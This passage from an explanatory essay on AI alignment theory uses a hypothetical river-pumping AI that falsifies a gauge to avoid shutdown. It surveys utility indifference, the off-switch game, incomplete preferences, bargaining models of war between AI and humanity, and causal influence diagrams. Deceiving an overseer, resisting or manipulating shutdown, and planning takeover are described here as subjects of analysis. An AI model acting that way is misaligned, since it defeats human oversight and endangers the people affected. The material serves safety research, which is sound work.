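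Carlsmith also admits that an AI that still cares about long-term results may turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. The river AI might stack sandbags around the gauge so that water pools there. The reading would be accurate at that spot, but the operator would still wrongly believe that the river was healthy. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by how well current models' good behavior carries over to new situations, but he still thinks relying on alien motives in an AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Shutdown experiments give mixed evidence on how far current models' behavior carries over.

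### Compensation for shutdown

If an AI resists shutdown because it would lose something, designers could try to compensate it for the loss. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, called *utility indifference*, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analyzed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, builds the same behavior into any AI it creates, and otherwise does its job.

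In their model, the AI has a normal utility function $U_N$ for its task and another, $U_S$, that rewards it for shutting down. Utility indifference combines them as follows:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

The compensation $\theta$ makes up the difference between what the AI expects if nobody presses the button and what it expects if somebody does:

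$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

In the river example, $\theta$ would be 100 when the AI draws at the full rate, because finishing is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0. Drawing at the full rate with a true gauge reading would then be worth 100 whether or not the operator pressed the button. Falsifying the reading would also be worth 100, so if that took any effort, the AI would not falsify it.

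The compensation has to be exactly right. If shutdown were worth 60, deception would be worth $100 - 40p$, which is more than the reduced rate's 90 if $p$ is below 0.25. Partial compensation makes the AI more willing to deceive, because it loses less if it is caught. If shutdown were worth 120, the AI would try to provoke the operator into pressing the button.

Exact compensation makes an AI indifferent to shutdown, but it leaves the AI with no reason to preserve its off-switch. If the switch rusted, the AI wouldn't put any effort into fixing it. If it wrote a smaller program to run the pumps, it wouldn't bother to make that program respond to the switch, and might even leave the switch out to save time.

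The formula above can also reward the AI for causing a shutdown, because it calculates the compensation from cases in which nobody presses the button. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a power shortage that would cut the value of the finished computation from 100 to 20. If the operator never presses the button, the AI's expected score is 60. But the AI could alarm her into pressing the button whenever there is a shortage. She would then leave the button alone only when there is no shortage, so the outcome without a press would be worth 100, and so would the compensation for a press. The AI would raise its expected score from 60 to 100 by manipulating her, without doing anything about the shortage. Soares and colleagues call this an incentive to manage the news. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

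In the river example, compensating the AI for shutdown can leave the town worse off even if the compensation works perfectly. The original AI spared the town when detection was good because it would lose the computation if it were shut down. The compensated AI loses nothing by shutdown, so the threat of shutdown no longer deters it from harming the town. To protect the town, the operator has to actually shut the AI down, and she does so only half the time.

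### Uncertainty about what the operator wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models an AI that has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The AI wants whatever its operator wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the operator decide. If the operator knows what she wants, her decision gives the AI useful information about it.

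Let $U_a$ be the value of the action to the operator, with shutdown worth 0. If she always makes the right choice, the value of deferring to her is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0)$$

The first term is what the AI expects if she permits the action only when it is good for her. The second is the best the AI can expect if it decides alone. $\Delta$ is never negative, and is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

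Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that drawing more water would be worth 10 to the operator, and a 20% chance that it would be worth $-20$. Acting at once is worth $8 - 4 = 4$. If the AI defers to her, she allows the drawing in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which is worth 8, so $\Delta$ is $8 - 4 = 4$. The AI also has a reason to keep the gauge accurate, because a false reading would make her decision less informative.

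The case for deferring is weaker if she can make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth $8 - 12e$, so the AI should defer only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the AI were 99% sure that the action was good, it should defer only if she were wrong less than about 2% of the time. As an AI grows more confident, it has less reason to let her decide, even though its confidence could be mistaken.

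Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that an error in how programmers represent the operator's possible preferences can remove an AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that even without such an error, an AI helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown when each knows things the other doesn't. The person might switch the AI off because she lacks information that it has. Letting the two communicate a little can even make the AI defer less often.

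This approach also assumes that designers have solved much of the original problem, because the AI in the off-switch game already has the operator's interests as its goal. The river AI's goal is to finish a computation, and it already knows what that is worth. It can learn nothing about its goal from the operator's opinion of the water level, so it gains nothing by deferring to her.

### No preference about running longer

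The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a way to make shutdown safe without first giving the AI the right goal. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves that agents meeting several innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley proposes dropping one of these conditions, that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

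His agents have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. An agent might prefer finishing two calculations in a month to finishing one, and ten in a year to five. But it would have no preference between running for a month and running for a year, however many calculations it finished in each.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, and still have none if the doctor's salary is raised slightly. If she were indifferent, the raise would make her prefer being a doctor. Indifference also wouldn't work for Thornley's purpose. An agent that was indifferent between every short outcome and every long one would be indifferent between two calculations in a month and ten in a year, and between ten in a year and one in a month. Consistency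 would then require it to be indifferent between two calculations and one in a month, so it would have no reason to do its job.

An agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited if it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it is open to an objection based on Omohundro's travelling example. Suppose the agent starts with two calculations in a month. It may swap this for five in a year, and then swap that for one in a month, because it has no preference between the two options in either swap. It would then have something it likes less than what it started with.

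Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Their agents collected coins in small gridworlds and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Each time an agent repeated a run length, the training reward for runs of that length shrank. The agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively at whichever length they chose.

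An AI can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. It can usually only change the odds, and only by giving up something else. An agent that delays its shutdown at random may therefore be safer than it sounds. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with preferences of this kind maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. It therefore won't give up anything just to make a longer run more likely.

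Suppose the river AI were like this, and falsifying the gauge took effort worth 1 point. It would compare the plans by what each achieves in a run of a given length. In a run that reaches the end, drawing at the full rate is worth 100 with a true reading and 99 with a false one. The false reading's only advantage is that it makes reaching the end more likely, which the AI ignores, so it would leave the gauge alone without needing compensation. But it would also ignore the risk that a true reading leads to shutdown, so it would prefer the full rate to the reduced rate, which is worth 90. The operator would again have to protect the town herself.

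The gridworld agents learned this pattern of choices in a simple setting, with no operator to predict or deceive. A system that can take people into account when it plans might learn to vary its behavior only where the training reward depends on it. Thornley's theorem applies to an AI that really has these preferences, so developers would still have to find out whether training had produced them.

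## When competition for resources leads to conflict

Two agents can want different things and still get in each other's way. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could succeed, since everything could be a red cube. But painting and cutting take energy, and if there isn't enough for both projects, they are probably at odds.

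Suppose one person wants 100 objects painted, another wants the same objects cut into cubes, and each job takes one unit of energy per object. With 200 units, both get everything they want. With only 150, some of the jobs can't be done, and each person would rather they were the other's. They don't disagree about color or shape, so another 50 units would end the dispute.

Whether there are enough resources also depends on how much the goals require, and an AI that pursues its goal relentlessly may seek almost all of the resources. Grace doubts that developers will want such an AI, because a less relentless one could do much of the same work with less damage.

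The AI and the town both have enough river water in spring but compete for it in August. If the AI only pumps water, the town's shortage is a side effect, however fierce the competition. But if the town applies to build a second intake upstream and the AI forges an environmental report to get the application rejected, the AI is opposing the town. Competing interests therefore don't amount to conflict by themselves, and we still need to explain why one side would act against the other.

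### Material, casualties and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and far more capable than they are. He gives several reasons why it would kill everyone, which fall into three groups according to the role people play in them.

An AI could use people as material, because living things contain energy that it could burn to carry out its plans slightly faster. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning a square meter of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. The AI could also use the sun, which contains vastly more energy, but it would still gain by harvesting living things as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them.

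A large project could also kill people as a side effect. If the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the earth would freeze, whether or not the AI had any use for human bodies.

Finally, people could be *rivals* to the AI, or could build a rival AI. A civilization that has just produced one superintelligence might produce another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to keep watch on all of them as they tried to evade it.

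Only the last of these cases involves opposition from the start, because the AI acts to prevent something people might try to do. An AI that burns people for fuel is using them as a means, as in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms, while people who freeze are harmed by a side effect. If humanity lost the ability to build AI, it would no longer be a rival, but people would still freeze when the collectors went up. People would probably resist being burned or frozen, which would give the AI a reason to oppose them in those cases too.

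Soares's argument assumes that the AI can win easily. An AI closer to human strength would have to consider what a fight would cost.

### The bargaining theory of war

According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), scholars once explained war mainly by the combatants' pursuit of victory but now understand it as a failure of bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting.

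The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this theory to people and AI systems of roughly human ability. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a resource worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, and the winner takes everything except a fraction $d$ that the war destroys. A therefore expects $p(1-d)$ from fighting, and B expects $(1-p)(1-d)$. Both would do at least as well from a deal that gives A a share $x$ if

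$$p(1-d)\ \le\ x\ \le\ 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

The distance between the two limits is always $d$, which is what the war would have destroyed. By not fighting, the two sides save this and can divide it between them.

In one of Goldstein's examples, one side has a 50% chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of the resource. If the two sides were the river AI and the town, disputing 100 units of water a day, each would expect $0.5 \times 80 = 40$ units from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 units, and the town the rest, would be at least as good for both as fighting.

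The AI doesn't need to care about the town to accept such a deal. Indifference even makes a deal more likely, because a hostile AI might turn down 60 units of water to see the town go thirsty, while an indifferent one considers only how much water it gets.

Fearon identified three ways in which rational parties could still end up at war:

- *private information*: each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate;
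- *commitment problems*: a deal exists that both prefer to war, but at least one side can't trust the other to keep it;
- *indivisible stakes*: the sides can't divide what they are fighting over.

He thought truly indivisible stakes were rare, because the parties can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Goldstein focuses on information and commitment problems, and argues that both would be unusually severe between people and AI.

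### Why people and AI might fail to agree

Suppose the AI and the town each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 56 units from a fight. No deal can satisfy both, because they would need 112 units and there are only 100. If each side put its chance at 60%, they would still be overconfident, but a deal would be possible because each would expect 48 units, leaving 4 to bargain over.

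Goldstein gives several reasons to expect people and AI to disagree seriously about their chances of winning a war. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning, and there have been no wars between people and AI to learn from. AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and they may analyze evidence differently from people. People who think of AI as a mere tool may also assume they are certain to win, and so see no reason to negotiate. Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war if both sides were uncertain in the same way, but these problems make their estimates less likely to match.

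Even if the two sides agree about their chances today, those chances may change. Suppose the river will be worth 100 units a year for ten years, and a fight would permanently reduce that value by a fifth. The AI and the town are evenly matched now, but after a year of upgrades the AI would have a 90% chance of winning. If the town fights now, it expects $0.5 \times 80 \times 10 = 400$ units.

If the town waits, the AI will expect 72 units a year from fighting, so it will never accept a deal that leaves the town more than 28. Even if the AI gave the town the whole river for the first year, the town could count on at most $100 + 9 \times 28 = 352$ units, so it does better by attacking immediately. An equal split for all ten years would give each side 500 units, which both prefer to war. But the town has no reason to believe that the AI would keep to the split once it was stronger.

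Goldstein expects shifts like this because developers keep training AI systems with more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI may help improve itself. The weaker side may see an attack coming and strike first. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch, for instance, would be weaker in every later dispute, so compromise over the switch would be unusually difficult.

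He also worries that a war may be hard to keep limited once it starts. In his model, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So each side should hold back, but only if it expects the other to do the same. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by observing conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. An AI may have no cities or civilians for such a limit to protect, and its data centers may stand in the middle of human cities.

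Goldstein's suggested remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, making peace more profitable, and even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, develop the idea of making peace profitable into a legal proposal. They start by modeling people and a misaligned AI as two players who can each attack the other or ignore it. In this table of their payoffs, the AI's comes first:

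| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard example of a commitment problem.

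Salib and Goldstein count shutting down, retraining or completely controlling an AI as attacks on it, because any of these would prevent it from pursuing its goal. Current law allows all three, since an AI is its owner's property. The owner also has a motive, because an owner whose AI shares 40% of their goals would find a replacement that shares 80% much more valuable. The owner gets the benefit of replacing the AI, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

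They also expect an AI to disable all of its opponents or none, because one that killed a single chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from many other people. Their model leaves out smaller acts of opposition, such as falsifying a gauge, which an AI might hope nobody notices. The river AI could deceive its operator for months without any of the losses of war.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein chose these to illustrate their assumptions, including that striking first is an advantage. They acknowledge that other games could fit the situation, including ones in which peace is easier to reach. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

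They argue that threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed wouldn't be enough either. They model this right as a transfer of 1,500 from people to the AI when people exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change what it does.

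But this peace is fragile. If attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have 3,999 to share with an AI that obeyed. They would have to give it at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting, so they would keep at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, but if they did, the AI would do better to attack. The AI might also doubt that people would respect a right that requires them to give up so much, especially if they feared it was becoming more powerful.

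### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then make ordinary deals with humans, such as designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. The AI and humanity couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

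Trade creates wealth because each side gets something it values more than what it gives up, whereas a right not to be deleted only moves wealth from people to the AI. Courts can enforce small deals, and the gains add up. In the original table, the AI gains 2,000 by attacking people who ignore it. If trade brought it 250 a year, and it valued future years as much as the present one, then after eight years peace would be worth more than an attack. People could make the same calculation. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because with these numbers each side should still attack if it expects the other to.

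Trade could also reduce smaller acts of opposition by improving the honest alternative, as the cooling tower did at the river. The AI there might sell spare computing time to a hospital and use the money to buy water from a farm with its own reservoir. It would then have less to gain from falsifying the gauge.

However, an AI that receives computing power as part of a deal may use it to become stronger, which could cause the kind of power shift that makes deals hard to keep. Salib and Goldstein say that private rights would not solve every problem, and they also consider imposing legal duties on AI systems. They restrict their argument to systems of moderate power, which might be able to defeat humanity but would take a real risk by trying.

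### When one side is far stronger

Stronger parties don't always destroy weaker ones. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young. The wolves leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which they catch more easily among the monkeys. The wolves may also keep other predators away. People could probably exterminate jellyfish at great expense, but swimming somewhere else is easier. Even rival criminal gangs often divide a city instead of fighting until only one is left. An optimist could add that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so we can't infer from an AI's power which it would choose.

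This is a good reason not to assume that a powerful AI would attack, but we can't judge how likely peace is by counting peaceful relationships in nature, because most species have nothing that people want. Those that live on land people want for farming have often done badly, even though the farmers had nothing against them. Swimming elsewhere avoids conflict only while there is somewhere that neither side needs.

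Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, people could remain useful trading partners even if AI became better than them at everything. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing computer chips should pay a person $20 to inspect a pipe, even if it could inspect the pipe faster itself.

Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. Comparative advantage shows that trading with someone is better than leaving them idle, but not that trading is better than taking their land, food and body and building something more useful. He points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

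The bargaining model gives a similar answer. Suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning, and war would destroy only 0.1% of the resources. A deal still exists, but people's share would be between about 0.1% and 0.2%. If the AI were certain to win at no cost, people would have no bargaining power. Goldstein accepts that his analysis doesn't apply in such cases, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. People's survival would then depend on whether the AI valued it for its own sake.

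### Whether slight concern would be enough

A very powerful AI might not have to value people much to spare them. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thinks keeping the earth livable might delay its plans by about a month, which would make little difference to it in the long run. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival could therefore determine whether the AI spares people.

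He also points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on things they care about only slightly, such as animals they will never see. He thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50% than 99%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, at first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. He later lowered this estimate to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that the AI would kill more than half.

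Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thinks giving an AI even slight concern for people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also thinks an AI that cared about something like people might replace them with an improved version, which he would count as killing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend this point in another online note, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* They imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Just as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the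 parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might make changes that people would hate.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They also imagine an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might make people repeat the same perfect day forever. Grace doubts that AI systems would make this kind of mistake. She writes that a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never does. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, the errors might be small enough to live with. She acknowledges that this wouldn't help if an AI pretended to have learned those values so that it would be released.

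Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Christiano mostly asks whether people would be killed, while Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether the survivors would have a life worth wanting. An AI could easily spare people's lives and still leave them without such a life.

An AI's slight concern for people also protects them less from deliberate opposition than from side effects. Suppose an AI values people's survival at a billionth of everything it hopes to gain. It would delay a project to save them if the delay reduced its gains by less than a billionth. But if leaving them free added even a one-in-a-million chance that they would defeat it, killing them would seem worthwhile to the AI.

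Christiano thinks a very advanced AI could make itself safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would rarely face this choice. A weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might be unable to make people harmless without using substantial resources. He considers it even more likely that people would die in a war between AI systems. An AI with no competitors loses little by waiting a few days, but an AI with rivals could lose most of what they are fighting over. An AI with rivals might therefore destroy the conditions people need to live, even if it would have spared them in peacetime.

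## Finding incentives to influence people with causal diagrams

The river AI has a reason to falsify the gauge because a healthy reading keeps the operator away from the switch, and the computation can finish only if she doesn't use it. If any link in this chain were missing, the AI would gain nothing from a false reading. Before building a system, designers can look for such chains by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the agent's utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives help predict a system's behavior even when we don't fully understand how it works inside.

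This kind of diagram can show that an AI would gain by influencing someone, but not whether the influence would be good or bad for that person. It also leaves out any harm that doesn't contribute to the AI's goal.

### Nodes, arrows and interventions

The diagrams have three kinds of node:

- A *decision node* stands for the agent's choice.
- A *chance node* stands for anything else that matters to the problem, such as the weather or a person's opinions.
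- A *utility node* stands for what the agent is trying to maximize.

Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. If an arrow runs from a variable into a decision node, the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. No arrows leave a utility node, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the system to change her opinions so that her clicks become easier to predict. The choice of posts is the decision, her opinions are a chance node, and her clicks are the utility. Posts affect clicks in two ways:

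$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \rightarrow \text{opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

To calculate anything, we also need a rule for every variable except the decision. The rule gives the variable's value from the nodes with arrows into it, plus some randomness if necessary. Suppose that political posts make the user's opinions extreme and other posts leave them moderate, and that she clicks this many times a day (the numbers are invented):

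| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| **Political posts** | 6 | 9 |
| **Other posts** | 7 | 4 |

Political posts bring 9 clicks and other posts bring 7, because political posts also make the user's opinions extreme. A system that maximizes clicks will therefore show her political posts.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. It cuts the arrows into that variable but leaves the arrows out of it intact. Intervening is different from observing the same value. When the operator at the river sees a low reading on an accurate gauge, she learns that the river is probably low. But if a technician forces the gauge to read low, the river doesn't change, though the operator still reacts to the reading.

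In a *nested counterfactual*, the agent makes one decision, but a single variable takes the value it would have had under another. For example, suppose the system shows political posts, but the user's opinions are what they would have been if it had shown other posts. She then has moderate opinions and clicks 6 times, so three of the original 9 clicks depended on the change in her opinions. The 6 clicks are written $U_{O_d}$, where $O$ stands for opinions, $U$ for clicks and $d$ for the decision to show other posts.

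### When an agent has an incentive to control something

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if the following holds for every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it chooses. The right side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left side is the utility it would expect if it acted the same way but $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision, $d$. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, states explicitly that the two sides need to differ for only one alternative $d$. In the recommender example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 9, so the system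 has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

Designers often know which variables affect which others without knowing by how much. Everitt and colleagues prove that they can still learn something from the arrows. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, and only if, there is a path along the arrows from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

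The dashed arrows can pass through any number of other variables. The proof has two halves:

1. If there is no path from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If there is no path from $X$ to utility, then changing $X$ leaves utility as it was. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.
2. If there is a complete path, some set of rules will produce an incentive. For example, let every variable on the path be 0 or 1 and copy the one before it, so that utility equals the decision. The best decision is 1. If $X$ took the value it would have had under 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0.

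Designers can rule out the incentive when the diagram has no path, whatever the numbers are. A path only makes the incentive possible, so they need the actual rules to find out whether it exists.

The path has to start at the decision because an agent might benefit from a change it can't bring about. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. If the program can't cause this, the potential benefit doesn't affect its play, so an account of what shapes its behavior should leave it out.

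The definition excludes side effects by also requiring the path to continue to utility. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's initial opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the invented example, her initial opinions were moderate, so political posts now score 6 and other posts score 7. The system shows her the other posts and has no incentive to change her opinions, because changing them would no longer affect its reward.

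Now suppose that she always enjoyed politics, so that political posts score 8 even with moderate opinions. The system will show them, and her opinions will become extreme just as before. This change is a side effect, because the predicted clicks would still be 8 if something prevented it. The system therefore has no incentive to influence her opinions, even though every optimal policy changes them.

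The predictions must also leave out any effect of earlier posts on her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts that users see one at a time. If the model learned from people whose feeds had already changed them, it might reward the system for changing others in the same way.

Everitt and colleagues connect this to Russell's concern that an advanced AI might manipulate its overseer to get reward. In their terms, such an AI has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behavior. Researchers have since used related models to define honesty, deception and manipulation, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, such as the true level of a river.

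### A diagram of the river

The following diagram is constructed to apply these ideas to the river AI, and does not come from Everitt and colleagues. It has these arrows:

- The AI's decision affects the river level, the gauge reading, the operator's chance of discovering a false reading, and how soon the computation could finish.
- The river level affects the town's taps. It also affects the gauge reading, unless the AI falsifies it.
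- The gauge reading and any discovery affect whether the operator shuts the AI down.
- Shutdown and the pumping rate determine whether and when the computation is complete, which determines the AI's utility.

The longest path to utility is

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{river level} \rightarrow \text{reading} \rightarrow \text{shutdown} \rightarrow \text{completion} \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

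The AI can also affect the reading directly, without changing the river level. But the path from the decision through the river level to the taps ends at the taps, so the AI has no incentive to control them, whatever numbers we choose.

The payoffs are still 100 for finishing at the full pumping rate, 90 for finishing at the reduced rate and 0 for shutdown. The operator still shuts the AI down after half of all low readings and after any false reading she discovers. She discovers a false reading with probability $p$, which we assume doesn't depend on the river level.

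If $p$ is 0.05, the AI does best by pumping at the full rate and falsifying the gauge, which has an expected value of 95. Suppose it does this, but the gauge shows the low level that an honest reading would have shown. The operator discovers the attempt 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, she sees the low reading and shuts the AI down half the time, so the AI's expected value is $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 47.5$. Because this differs from 95, the AI has an incentive to control the reading. But if we raise the river to a healthy level and change nothing else, the gauge still shows the false reading and the expected value is still 95. The AI therefore has no incentive to control the river level, even though the diagram has a path through it.

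If $p$ is 0.2, falsifying the gauge is worth only 80, so the AI does best by drawing less water, which is worth 90. If the river were low anyway, the accurate gauge would show this and the operator would shut the AI down half the time, so the AI would expect 45. It now has an incentive to control the river level, which it does by leaving water in the river.

| Change, with the AI's decision held fixed | $p = 0.05$: falsifying is best | $p = 0.2$: drawing less is best |
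|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 90 |
| Gauge reading becomes low | 47.5 | 45 |
| River level becomes what it would be at the other pumping rate | 95 | 45 |
| Taps become what they would be at the other pumping rate | 95 | 90 |

The AI has an incentive to control the town's river only when it protects the river. When the AI drains the river, the low water is a side effect. A designer who treated every incentive to control something people need as a warning would worry when the AI protects the river, but not when it drains the river.

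The definition also doesn't distinguish between an agent that would prefer more of something and one that would prefer less, because it only tests whether two expected utilities differ. Suppose we add an arrow from the taps to utility. The AI now has an incentive to control the taps, whether its designers reward it for supplying the town or reverse a sign by mistake and reward it for leaving the town dry.

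An instrumental control incentive therefore means that an AI's effect on something is useful to the AI, but it doesn't establish hostility or opposition. The river AI has an incentive to control the gauge reading in both columns of the table, but in one it gets a healthy reading by lying and in the other by leaving enough water in the river.

### Responding to what people do

An AI that opposes people also adjusts when they respond. Everitt and colleagues say there is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy would make a different decision after some change to that variable. They note that designers may want an AI to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when someone tells it to.

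Suppose the river AI can see the operator's inspection budget before it acts, and that a large budget raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.2. The large budget changes the AI's best decision from falsifying the gauge to drawing less water, so the AI has a response incentive on the budget. The danger is that it will go back to falsifying the gauge if the budget is cut.

But an AI can have both kinds of incentive without opposing anyone. The considerate AI slows its pumps when the school fills its pool. It has a response incentive on the school's plans and an instrumental control incentive on the taps, but it helps the people it responds to.

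### Removing an incentive without removing the harm

If designers don't want an AI to gain by influencing something, they can change how they score its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general way to do this. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. It may be wrong for designers to rank these beliefs from best to worst, but they can still want a system that doesn't gain by changing them.

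A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate variable. Let $Z$ be that variable, $a$ the action and $\bar{a}$ a default action that the designers choose. Apart from a constant, the score for $a$ is

$$U_{a,\;Z_{\bar a}}$$

This is a nested counterfactual. The agent takes action $a$, but its score is calculated as if $Z$ had the value it would have had under the default. The agent can't improve its score by changing $Z$, so it has no incentive to do so.

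Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts and is worth only 1. If it takes the short path, the ice cream is still good and is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent could push him into the water and take the short path. An ordinary agent does this because 10 is more than 1.

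Now suppose the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every score as if he were still on the path. Barging him aside no longer makes the short path worth anything, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the score takes his new position as its starting point and the agent uses the short path. The agent adapts to where he is, but doesn't gain by moving him. (In the earlier terms he is an obstacle, though the same method would apply if the agent wanted to use him as a means.)

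Subtracting 11 points for barging would also have worked. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but their method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

At the river, the designers might treat the gauge reading as delicate, with the reduced pumping rate as the default. They would then score every action as if the gauge showed the healthy reading that the reduced rate produces. With $p$ at 0.05, this gives:

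| Action | Ordinary expected value | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Full rate, true reading | 50 | 100 |
| Reduced rate, true reading | 90 | 90 |
| Full rate, false reading | 95 | 95 |

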